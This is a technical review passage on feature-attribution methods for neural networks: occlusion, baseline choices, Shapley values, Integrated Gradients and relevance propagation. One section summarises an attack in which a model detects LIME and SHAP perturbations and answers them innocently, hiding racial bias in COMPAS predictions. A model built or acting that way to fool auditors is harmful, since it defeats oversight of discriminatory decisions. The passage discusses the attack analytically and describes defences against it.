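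Redundancy also explains why occlusion uses patches. *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding* (2021), which studies networks that search telescope images for galaxies whose gravity bends light, notes that a single pixel has a negligible effect on the classification. It instead blanked out rings five pixels wide around the central galaxy, because the light in such systems varies with distance from the centre. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compared square patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide and settled on 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps. Because this choice was based on how the maps look, 35 pixels may not match the size of the parts the network uses.

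### Baseline, marginal and conditional replacement

Covert and colleagues require a proper removal to meet two conditions. The result must depend only on the features that remain, and it must equal the ordinary output when no features are removed. Blurring fails the first condition because it leaves some information about the removed features in the image. For example, a mountain is still recognizable after blurring.

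Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, compare three common choices. If S is the set of kept features, the output after removing the rest is:

- **Baseline:** f(kept values, fixed replacement values).
- **Marginal:** the average of f(kept values, r), where r comes from the data without regard to the kept values.
- **Conditional:** the average of f(kept values, r), where r comes only from cases that share the kept values.

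Suppose a medical model uses height and weight, and we remove the weight of a patient who is 190 cm tall. Baseline replacement might use the average weight of all patients. Marginal replacement tries the weights of all patients in turn, including those of small children. Conditional replacement uses only the weights of patients who are 190 cm tall.

Two perfectly correlated features show how much the choice matters. Let a and b each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let them always have the same value. The model is f = a, so it never uses b. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1, and leave-one-out gives these scores:

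| Replacement | Output without a | Score for a | Output without b | Score for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zero | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Marginal replacement draws a as 0 half the time, so the average output falls to 0.5. Conditional replacement draws a given that b is 1, so a is always 1 and the output doesn't change. Feature a then scores zero, even though it is the only feature the model uses. Removing both features lowers the average output to 0.5 under either method, but Shapley averaging divides this drop of 0.5 differently. It assigns the whole drop to a under marginal replacement, but under conditional replacement it assigns 0.25 each to a and b, which the model never uses.

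A second model, g = b, agrees with f on every input that can occur. Conditional replacement therefore gives the two models identical scores, while marginal replacement distinguishes them by testing them on inputs such as (0, 1), which never occur. Covert and colleagues argue that conditional replacement is the only choice consistent with the standard axioms of probability. That is a good reason to use it for measuring how much information a feature provides about the output, but a poor reason to use it for finding out which inputs a model uses, as an auditor would when checking whether a lending model uses the applicant's sex.

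Testing on impossible inputs can also produce scores that reflect behavior the model never shows in use. The model h = a + 10(a − b) also agrees with f on every real input, because a − b is always zero. For the input (1, 1), marginal replacement assigns scores of 5.5 to a and −5 to b, although the model's real outputs are only ever 0 or 1. The scores correctly describe how h responds to (0, 1) and (1, 0), but h will never receive those inputs in use.

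Anyone who reads removal scores as importance assumes that the replacement carries no information of its own and that the network's response to the altered input shows how it handles the original.

### Replacements that carry information

A removed feature is often replaced with zero, but what zero represents depends on how the data is encoded. Zero is black in a network that takes raw pixel values, but roughly a neutral grey in Zeiler and Fergus's network, because they subtracted the average training image from every photograph.

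Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, and adjusted its first-layer biases to compensate. The two networks have the same weights and give the same output for every digit.

We can see how the shift affects the scores with a single unit. Suppose it computes 2x, and x = 1. After the shift, the equivalent unit computes 2x′ + 2, and x′ = 0. Both output 2. Replacing the input with zero reduces the first output to 0 but leaves the second at 2, because its input was already zero.

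Kindermans and colleagues found the same dependence in gradient times input and in Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, both of which produced different maps for the two networks. Plain gradients gave the same map for both networks, as did Integrated Gradients with a black image as the baseline, defined as the lowest pixel value in the data. When they added a checkerboard pattern to every image instead of a constant, the black baseline also failed, and the checkerboard appeared in the map.

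Applying the same shift to the baseline fixes this particular problem. A uniformly black image in the checkerboard encoding corresponds to a patterned image in the original one, so the experiment had in effect changed the baseline. Users should therefore define absence by what it represents and then convert it to numbers, but they still have to decide what absence should look like in a photograph.

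Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2025), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, argue that every standard baseline works poorly for some images. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients shares the weakness of gradient times input and had trouble identifying dark parts of objects, such as the hull of a boat. With a blurred baseline, it failed on blurred photographs. If the training data included blurred images, the network may also classify the blurred version just as confidently as the original, in which case the baseline hardly represents the absence of features.

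Their alternative computes a new baseline for each image. They first change the network's weights slightly, in the direction that most increases its error on that image, to get a temporary network that has partly unlearned the image. They then search near the original image for a version that makes the original network respond the way the temporary network responds to the unchanged image, and use that version as the baseline.

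A good baseline should let the network's confidence rise steadily on the way from the baseline to the image. Choi and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, where 1 means confidence never falls. Their baselines averaged 0.89 to 0.99 on six image classifiers, compared with 0.28 to 0.88 for ordinary Integrated Gradients.

That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search is designed to find a baseline that lowers the network's confidence. The baseline must also stay within a fixed distance of the image, so it may be an adversarial example, in which a person still sees the object but the network responds as if it were gone. Each image has its own baseline, so differences in scores between two images can also come from the baselines.

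### Inputs the network never saw in training

A photograph with a grey square in it is an out-of-distribution input for a network trained on ordinary photographs. A common objection to removal methods is that the output may have changed because information was removed or because the input became strange, and nobody can tell which. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this objection weak. They argue that, for a given trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the change in output. Training on such inputs would have produced a different model.

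Hase and colleagues' own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model has learned from data, but the response to an unfamiliar input also depends on accidents such as the random starting weights. Their example is the language model BERT, trained further to judge the sentiment of single words. Replacing the only word with BERT's mask token creates an input that this training never included. Every score is the output for the word minus the output for the mask, but the training data did not determine what the output for the mask should be.

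For example, suppose a model gives a word a 0.95 probability of being positive. If the model happens to give the mask 0.9, the word scores 0.05. If a model trained from another random start gives the mask 0.2, the same word scores 0.75, although both models have learned the same thing about it.

Hase and colleagues then measured how much different replacements disturb a model. They trained BERT and the related model RoBERTa ten times each on two tasks, classifying the sentiment of film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in five ways and used the remaining accuracy to judge how familiar the altered texts were to the model. Inserting the mask token and blocking the model's attention to the removed positions preserved accuracy best. Replacing a token's internal vector with zeros reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage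 points more than the mask token did.

The fifth method had another language model fill the gaps with plausible words and averaged over the results. Hase and colleagues call this marginalising, but the fillings depend on the remaining words, so this report classes it as conditional replacement. It produces the most natural text, yet the classifier's accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best method. One possible reason is that the plausible words add evidence of their own. If the gap in "the film was ___" becomes "dull", the text is ordinary but the classifier will probably change its answer. Accuracy after removal therefore depends on both how strange the input is and what information the replacement contains.

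### Hiding a bias from LIME and SHAP

If a model can recognise altered inputs, its developer can make it behave differently on them. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this to fool two widely used methods. LIME perturbs an input many times and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to perturbed copies close to the original. SHAP replaces sets of features with values from background data and divides the change in output among them using Shapley values.

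The deceptive model combines three parts. A biased classifier makes the real decisions, an innocent-looking one answers everything else, and a detector chooses between them:

output = biased(x) if x looks like real data, otherwise innocent(x)

Slack and colleagues trained the detector, a random forest (a collection of decision trees), to distinguish real records from copies perturbed as LIME or SHAP would perturb them.

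One test used COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. The biased classifier predicted reoffending from race alone, and the innocent one used a made-up feature unrelated to race. In one example, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 and every other feature zero before the attack. After the attack, it gave race zero and the made-up feature 0.42. On held-out COMPAS records, the attack moved race out of first place in all of LIME's explanations and 84% of SHAP's. When the innocent classifier used two made-up features, the figure for SHAP fell to 67%.

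The attack succeeds only if the model still makes biased decisions on real records. The models built to fool LIME agreed with the biased classifier on every held-out record in all three datasets. Those built to fool SHAP agreed on 91% of COMPAS records but only 75% of records in a dataset on crime in US communities. The attack also needs a good detector. LIME became very vulnerable once the detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, passed 0.8. The attack began to affect SHAP's explanations at about 0.45, but hiding the bias completely required a very accurate detector.

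None of these models was a neural network, but LIME and SHAP use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they would treat a neural network the same way. An honest developer would not build such a detector, but the attack still matters for ordinary models because, like the function h, it relies on the fact that training data does not determine what a model does on inputs unlike that data.

### What conditional replacement protects against

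Lin and colleagues calculate how far two similar models can differ once features are missing. Suppose their outputs differ by at most d within some region of inputs, no output is larger than B in size, and a filled-in input lands in that region with probability Q. Then, for any set of kept features,

difference after removal ≤ d·Q + 2B·(1 − Q)

Slack and colleagues' deceptive model is meant to match the biased one on real data, so we can take the region to be the real data and set d = 0. For probabilities, B = 1. If 90% of the filled-in inputs are realistic, the two models' outputs after removal can differ by at most 0.2. If only 10% are realistic, the limit is 1.8, which is uninformative because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

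Conditional replacement uses only realistic inputs, so Q = 1 and two models that agree on all real data must receive the same scores. The deceptive model can no longer get the innocent model's scores, because its detector never receives an artificial input. Lin and colleagues also cite earlier work that used conditional replacement to uncover hidden features.

The same analysis shows a disadvantage of conditional replacement. Suppose that moving the input by a small distance t can change the model's output by at most L·t. Baseline and marginal replacement preserve this limit, but conditional replacement raises it to (L + 2BM)·t, where M limits how quickly the distribution of the missing features changes with the kept ones. For two standardised features with a bell-shaped joint distribution and B = 1, Lin and colleagues' formula for M makes the added term 2BM about 1.2 at a correlation of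 0.5 and about 10 at a correlation of 0.99. These are upper limits and actual scores may be much more stable, but the guarantee is weakest for strongly correlated features, which are also the ones that make marginal replacement unrealistic.

The mathematics assumes an exact conditional average, but in practice users have to estimate it. Lin and colleagues describe this as more complex and error-prone than the alternatives. Errors in the estimate can reintroduce unrealistic inputs.

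### Training the model on masked inputs

Another solution is to train the model on inputs with features removed. (Some evaluation methods similarly retrain a separate model after removal.) Hase and colleagues added a masked copy of every text to the training data, keeping the label and 5% to 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. On masked texts, accuracy rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the replacement methods almost disappeared.

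Training on masked texts also changed what the explanations seemed to show. On the sentence-pair task, the researchers searched at random for small sets of tokens that would preserve the model's confidence. With the sets they found, confidence rose by 1.5 points on average for ordinary models but fell by 15.4 points for models trained on masked texts. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a set of tokens that pushes confidence to an extreme. Some of the sets that looked sufficient in the ordinary models may therefore have preserved confidence because the remaining text was unfamiliar.

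Covert and colleagues point out that a classifier trained this way learns to estimate the probability of the label given the features that remain. This is close to conditional replacement and has the same effect on correlated features. If the model learns to use b whenever a is masked, removing a will change the output little, however much the model relies on a when both are present. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their training may not eliminate the influence of the random starting weights.

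*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) applies the idea from the start of training. Its model, Steerling-8B, is trained to restore text in which a random share of the tokens, from none to all, is masked. It therefore learns to treat the mask token as meaning roughly "no information at this position". Language models trained only to predict the next token have no such learned baseline.

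Madsen and colleagues require an attribution to meet two conditions. *Agreement* means that the scores predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance. *Validity* means that the model was trained on that kind of intervention. They argue that gradients fail the first condition and that SHAP and occlusion fail the second when they use replacements that did not occur in training.

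Training a model on masked text makes it valid to replace tokens with masks, but does not guarantee that attribution scores agree with the effects of removing tokens. A leave-one-out score measures the effect of removing one token, so it agrees with that effect exactly, but the sum of two scores may not predict the effect of removing both tokens. Steerling-8B's token scores come from Integrated Gradients, which moves gradually from the mask's internal vector to the token's. Madsen and colleagues describe this as a path of states the model was trained on, but training on masked text covers only the two ends, not the blends of mask and token in between.

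Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The comparison does not isolate masking's effect on performance, because the model also has to route its predictions through human-readable concepts. The larger practical limitation is that the method requires training a new model, so it cannot explain one already in use.

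### Realistic replacements and edits

For an existing image classifier, a generative model can fill the removed region with plausible content. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler, 2021) describes a trade-off between crude and generative replacements. Crude replacements make the image so unusual that unimportant regions look important. A generator may instead restore what was removed, which can make important regions look unimportant. Conditional replacement restored a from b in this way in the two-feature example.

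Popescu and colleagues use knockoffs, a technique from statistics. Knockoffs are substitute values that have the same statistical relationships with one another as the originals but resemble the originals as little as possible. In tests on handwritten digits, the quality of the knockoffs depended heavily on the generator, and a version with a larger internal code overfitted and gave worse results. The better knockoffs often looked like a typical example of the same digit or like a complementary digit, so although they were realistic, they still contained information about digits.

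Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, change one property of the image rather than removing a feature. They use an image-editing model to darken a dog's fur in steps, run the classifier on each version, and average the size of the change in output per step. The edit is meant to change only the colour, whereas a patch over the dog removes its colour, shape and texture together, so occlusion cannot isolate the effect of colour.

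They tested the method on cat-versus-dog classifiers, two of which were trained on data where fur colour almost determined the label. In one example, both switched their prediction when the fur colour changed, while a classifier trained on unbiased data still predicted correctly. Darkening the background had less than a tenth of the effect of changing the fur colour.

Penzel and Denzler then compared how well different methods indicate whether an edit will change a classifier's prediction. For the classifier trained on dark cats and light dogs, their score was right 84% of the time, compared with 68% for occlusion, 61% for SHAP and 59% for LIME. For the unbiased classifier, all the methods were right about 85% of the time. The comparison favours their score because they calculate it from the classifier's outputs on the edited images, while the other methods were judged indirectly, by how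 much their maps changed after the edit.

The approach also requires the user to name the property in advance, so it can confirm a suspicion about fur colour but cannot identify a property that nobody suspected. Edits sometimes fail or alter something else, so someone has to inspect the images. Penzel and Denzler present the method as a complement to attribution maps, since occlusion can point to a region that nobody suspected and an edit can then test which of the region's properties matters.

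## Dividing the change in output among the features

Removing features one at a time gives each feature a score, but the scores may not add up to the output they are meant to explain. Two small functions show this. Both have features a and b between 0 and 1, an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0):

OR: f = min(1, a + b)
AND: f = ab

The OR and AND of two features, a and b, both output 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline. For OR, removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1 because the other is enough to produce it. Both features therefore score 0, and the scores account for none of the output. For AND, removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1 and the scores sum to 2, although the output is only 1.

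The gradient gives the same scores. At (1, 1), the gradient of OR is (0, 0) because OR is flat there, and the gradient of AND is (b, a), which is (1, 1).

Many methods avoid such totals by requiring completeness:

sum of the scores = f(x) − f(baseline)

Ancona and colleagues list "summation to delta" and "efficiency" as other names for completeness, and Lundberg and Lee (2017) call it "local accuracy" in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced SHAP. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. A score of 0.3 means that the feature added 0.3 units to the output, and a negative score means that it reduced the output by that amount. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) consider completeness most useful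 when the output's numerical value matters, as in a model that sets insurance premiums.

Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions. For both OR and AND, the attributions (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (5, −4) are all complete, so a method also needs a rule for dividing the total among the features.

### The Shapley value

One way to get a complete set of scores is to start at the baseline, restore the features one by one, and credit each with the resulting change in output. The changes add up to the full difference because each step begins where the last one ended. However, the scores depend on the order in which the features are restored. For OR, the first feature restored gets 1 and the other gets 0, while for AND the last one gets the 1.

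A feature's Shapley value is the average of its scores over all possible orders. With two features there are two orders, and a gets 1 in one and 0 in the other, so its Shapley value is 1/2. The same holds for b, so the result is (1/2, 1/2) for both functions.

With more features, many orders give feature i the same credit, because only the set S of features that arrived before it matters. Of the d! orders of d features, |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! have exactly the set S before i. The Shapley value is therefore

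φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. (The choice of replacement for absent features determines v.)

Lundberg and Lee compared the Shapley value with people's judgement using a story in which three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and share a profit of $5, set by the best result. Removing the men one at a time gives scores of $1, $0 and $0, which leaves $4 unassigned. The Shapley value averages what each man adds to the profit over all the orders in which the men could join. The best scorer adds $5 if he joins before the runner-up and $1 if he joins after him, so he gets $3. The runner-up adds $4 or nothing, so he gets $2, and the third man gets nothing. In this story and another about symptoms of an illness, people's divisions agreed much better with Shapley values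 than with the scores of LIME or DeepLIFT. These results are evidence of what people consider a fair split, but neither story involved a neural network.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule satisfies these four axioms:

- **Completeness:** the scores sum to the full difference in output.
- **Symmetry:** two features that make the same difference to every set of other features get the same score.
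- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes the output scores zero.
- **Additivity:** if a function is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for those two.

Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which is easy to follow for OR. When each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), OR equals a + b − ab. Feature b has no effect on the term a, so b scores zero there by the dummy axiom and a scores the full 1 by completeness. The term b works the same way. The features are interchangeable in −ab, so each scores −1/2 by symmetry and completeness. By additivity, a's total score is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Any function of present and absent features is a weighted sum of products like these, so the axioms determine every score.

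The proof also shows why OR and AND give their features equal scores. AND has only a product term worth 1, which the two features share. OR has a separate term worth 1 for each feature, plus a shared product term worth −1. The Shapley value splits the product term equally between the features and adds each half to that feature's own term, so each feature scores 1/2 in AND and 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 in OR.

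### Estimating Shapley values with fewer runs

The formula uses v(S) for every set of features, and d features have 2ᵈ sets. Computing it takes about a million runs of the network for 20 features and about a billion for 30. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features.

The simplest shortcut is to average over a random sample of the orders. The estimate is correct on average, and quadrupling the number of orders halves its typical error. But each order still takes about one run of the network per feature. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a single order requires 10,000 runs for a greyscale image of 100 × 100 pixels.

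Each run in this scheme also informs at most two scores, that of the feature that has just arrived and that of the next one. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses every run for all the scores. It chooses random sets of features, runs the network with only those features present, and fits a linear function to the outputs:

g(S) = φ₀ + the sum of φᵢ over the features i in S

In the fit, a set of s features has the weight

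(d − 1) / [(number of sets of size s) · s · (d − s)]

With four features, each set of one or three has a weight of 1/4 and each set of two has a weight of 1/8. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces g to match the output at the baseline and at the input, so the scores are complete. Lundberg and Lee proved that if the fit includes all 2ᵈ sets, the coefficients φᵢ are exactly the Shapley values. In their tests on two decision trees, one with 10 features and one with 100, KernelSHAP needed fewer runs than sampling orders to reach the same accuracy. It can still need many runs, and they used 50,000 samples when explaining a classifier of handwritten digits.

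For both OR and AND, the coefficients must sum to 1, and the only sets left to fit are {a} and {b}. For AND, both sets have an output of 0, so the fit minimises φₐ² + φ_b², which gives 1/2 each. For OR, both have an output of 1, so the fit minimises (1 − φₐ)² + (1 − φ_b)², which also gives 1/2 each. The fitted value for a single feature is 1/2 too high for AND and 1/2 too low for OR. These errors would distinguish the functions, but KernelSHAP reports only the coefficients.

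Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, also fit products of features, then divide each product's coefficient equally among the features in it. In their experiments, this estimated Shapley values more accurately than KernelSHAP. Most current estimators use paired sampling, which runs each random set of features together with its complement (the features the set leaves out). Researchers knew that this improved accuracy but not why. Fumagalli and colleagues explain it by proving that KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives exactly the same scores as a fit that includes every product of two features, without having to fit those products.

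Another improvement, analysed in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), is to choose sets of every size equally often. The number of runs needed to bring the error of the linear fit within a factor of 1 + ε of the smallest possible error grows roughly as d·log d + d/ε. This is far below 2ᵈ, but the guarantee is weaker for a network with strong interactions, because the smallest possible error is then large.

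### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, restores all the features together instead of one at a time. The input moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x, passing through the points

x′ + t·(x − x′), with t going from 0 to 1

Over a very short stretch of this line, the change in output is the sum of each feature's rate multiplied by the distance that feature moves. The method credits each feature with its own term and adds up the terms along the line:

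score for feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average rate for feature i along the line)

The scores are complete because the changes over all the short stretches add up to f(x) − f(x′).

Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), a and b rise together steadily from 0 to 1. For AND, the rate for a equals b, so it averages 1/2. For OR, the rate for a is 1 until a + b reaches 1, halfway along the line, and 0 after that, so it also averages 1/2. The scores for b are the same by symmetry.

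| Method | OR: a, b | OR: sum | AND: a, b | AND: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Removal of one feature | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |

The two complete methods give scores that sum to the change in output, but with this baseline the scores are the same whether the two features duplicate each other or are both required. Scores of (1/2, 1/2) therefore don't show whether deleting a would leave the output unchanged or reduce it to zero. The incomplete scores differ between the two cases, but a constant function would also get the (0, 0) they give for OR.

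Integrated Gradients uses gradients, but it is a large-perturbation method because its scores describe the difference between the input and a baseline that may be far away. The scores also change with the baseline. Ancona and colleagues clarify this by writing removal in the same form. Removing feature i changes the output by the feature's value times the output's average rate of change as that feature alone moves from zero to its value. For AND, b stays at 1 while a moves, so the rate for a is 1 throughout. Under Integrated Gradients, b moves too, which halves the average rate.

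In practice, a program computes the gradient at evenly spaced points and averages the gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct difference, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(x′) and adding points if the two differ. If the points end at the input itself, 20 points give each input of AND a score of 0.525, for a total of 1.05. A single point gives gradient times input, with its total of 2. Comparing the sums detects errors in the averaging, but not a poor choice of baseline.

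### Different paths and different baselines

The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients agree on OR and AND, but they can disagree even about the sign of a score. The small rectifier network from the section on gradients is an example:

f = max(0, 2a + b) + 4·max(0, a − 3b)

At (1, 1) the output is 3. With a baseline of zero, a alone gives 6 and b alone gives 1. The Shapley value of a is the average of 6 and 3 − 1 = 2, which is 4. The Shapley value of b is the average of 1 and 3 − 6 = −3, which is −1. Integrated Gradients gives scores of 2 for a and 1 for b. It follows the line where a and b are equal, and a − 3b is never positive there, so the second unit stays off and the scores don't reflect its effect. Both pairs of scores sum to 3.

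Restoring one feature at a time also traces a path from the baseline to the input, along the edges of a box instead of through the middle. The Shapley value averages over all d! such paths. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman, from the economics of cost sharing. It shows that only methods that add up gradients along paths from the baseline, or averages of such methods, satisfy completeness, the dummy axiom, linearity (a slightly more general form of additivity) and implementation invariance. Implementation invariance means that two networks computing the same function get the same scores.

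The straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike, but averaging over all the edge paths does so too, so symmetry alone does not determine which method to use. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two on min(a, b), with a = 1, b = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to a, because a is the smaller value all along the line and b never affects the output. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because raising either one alone leaves the output at zero. The researchers call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

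Lundberg and Lee argue that the Shapley value is the only correct choice because it alone combines completeness with consistency. Consistency means that if a feature contributes at least as much to every set of other features in one model as in another, its score in the first model must not be lower. Integrated Gradients breaks this rule. The functions ab/3 and min(a, b) have the same output whenever each feature is either at its input value or at zero, so every contribution is the same, but Integrated Gradients gives scores of (1/2, 1/2) for ab/3 and (1, 0) for min(a, b). Whether that is a fault depends on whether partly restored features should count. The Shapley value does not depend on the outputs for partly restored features, so it is the same for both functions.

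The baseline can matter as much as the path. Moving the baseline for AND from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the Integrated Gradients scores from (1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1), because on the line from (1, 0) to (1, 1), a doesn't change and the output's rate of change with respect to b is always 1. The Shapley values change in the same way.

For OR, the output at (1, 0) is already 1, so there is no difference to divide and both features score 0. This baseline therefore distinguishes OR from AND, but only because it limits the comparison to what b adds when a is already present.

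### Layer-wise relevance propagation

A third approach divides the output using the network's internal values, without running the network on altered inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation treats the whole output as the "relevance" of the output unit. Each unit then passes its relevance back to the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed to its sum, so one backward pass scores every feature.

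In the rectifier network above, the output of 3 comes entirely from the first unit, where a contributes 2 to the sum and b contributes 1. The scores are therefore (2, 1), the same as gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues prove that the basic propagation rule gives the same scores as gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinear units are rectifiers. In such networks the rule has the same weaknesses, such as giving b a positive score here even though removing b would double the output.

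Saturation is another of these weaknesses. The function f = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b) computes OR with a rectifier. At (1, 1) the rectifier is off and the output comes from the constant 1, so the constant receives all the relevance and the features receive none. DeepLIFT avoids this by comparing each unit with its value at the baseline. Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the sum inside the rectifier falls from 1 to −1 and the rectifier's output falls from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT uses the average slope, 1/2, and attributes 1/2 to each feature.

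Relevance propagation can also give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, a paper from the BlackboxNLP workshop, show this with the product of 2, 3 and 4. A common rule for multiplication gives each factor half of the relevance. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the output of 24 divides into 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each factor 24 either way. (Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give 8 each.)

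The rule matters for transformers, the networks behind current language models, because their attention layers multiply attention weights by the values they combine. You et al. compared two ways of handling this multiplication. AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to the weights and uses a linear approximation to pass it back through the softmax that produced them. CP-LRP treats the weights as fixed and sends all the relevance through the values.

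They built two small digit classifiers without a softmax that computed the same function but did their multiplications in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79, while leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both. They then applied the methods to the language model BERT, trained to judge the sentiment of short passages from SST and longer film reviews from IMDB. For each text, they measured the correlation between each method's token scores and the leave-one-out scores.

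| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

You et al. conclude that passing relevance through the softmax is a major source of error. Skipping this step helped most in the middle and later layers. The evidence is much stronger for SST than for IMDB, where skipping it made little difference, and all the evidence comes from one fairly small model.

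A low correlation with leave-one-out also does not necessarily indicate an error. Leave-one-out gives zero to both features of OR, while a complete method has to divide 1 between them. The results of You and colleagues suggest that this matters for real text. They also removed tokens cumulatively, in order of their scores, and measured how well each method separated important tokens from unimportant ones. On IMDB, leave-one-out scored 3.14, against 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP. One likely reason is that long reviews repeat the same opinion, so removing any single word changes little.

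### The dispute over completeness

Researchers also disagree about whether scores should add up to the change in output. Apollo Research's forum post *Interpretability* defends Integrated Gradients for measuring how strongly features in one layer affect those in the next. It adopts Friedman's conditions, including completeness, and adds that if the axes are rotated so that the whole activation vector lies along one of them, that axis should get all the credit. The post sketches a proof that only the straight path meets this added condition.

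One commenter was sceptical of the method and rejected completeness itself. The commenter thought that nobody needs the property and that no sensible method can provide it, whether for explaining a network or assigning credit for a decision. The commenter also saw no reason to care about the function's slope at the baseline. OR illustrates that complaint well, because all the credit that Integrated Gradients assigns comes from the half of the line nearer the baseline, and none from the region around the actual input.

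The respondent defended completeness as a form of normalisation, arguing that scores hardly count as attributions without some limit on their total. The respondent also asked whether the commenter would reject Shapley values for ordinary cooperative games too, since they rest on the same requirement, but admitted to not being particularly confident.

The normalisation argument is convincing when someone wants to add scores together. Sundararajan and colleagues, for example, report that pairs of bonded atoms supplied 46% of a chemistry model's score for one molecule and all other pairs −3%. Such percentages would mean little if the scores could total 0 or 2 for an output of 1, as removal scores do on OR and AND. The sceptic has the better case when someone wants to know what deleting a feature will do, because the removal score measures that effect directly and dividing the credit to reach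 the right total obscures it.

Apollo Research did not keep completeness throughout its own work either. To measure the strength of a connection over a whole dataset, it takes the root mean square of the scores for individual inputs, so that positive and negative scores don't cancel. It acknowledges in the post that these scores are no longer complete but reports that they work well enough in practice. It also says it has no principled way to choose the baseline, and every complete score depends on that choice.

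## What an additive score does not tell

Complete scores add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input, but people often use them to predict how the output would respond if one feature changed. One study of clinical trials interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) discusses that study and proves that such conclusions can be no more reliable than random guessing.

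### One score, opposite slopes

For example, suppose a function has a single feature and f(x) = x, with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. Completeness requires the feature's score to be f(1) − f(0) = 1.

The function could instead zigzag between x = 0.8 and x = 1.2. It would rise from 0.8 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, fall to 0.9 at x = 1.1, and rise to 1.2 at x = 1.2. The output at the input would still be 1 and the output at the baseline would be unchanged, so the score would still be 1. But the slope at the input would be −1, so a small increase in x would lower the output. If the function were flat around the same point, the slope would be zero and the score would still be 1.

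A feature can also have a negative score when a small increase in it raises the output. For example, if f(x) falls in a straight line from 5 at x = 0 to 0.9 at x = 0.9, and f(x) = x from there to 1.1, the score at x = 1 is f(1) − f(0) = 1 − 5 = −4, but the slope at that point is +1.

Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many features. Their theorem has five premises:

1. The method is complete.
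2. The method is linear. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.
3. At least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of the input that the user is asking about.
4. The model could be any member of a rich class, which includes functions that behave in the way the user is asking about near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere. Rectifier networks of reasonable size form such a class.
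5. The user draws a conclusion from the scores alone.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy the first two. Linearity extends the one-feature argument to larger models because it allows a model in which the other features contribute nothing.

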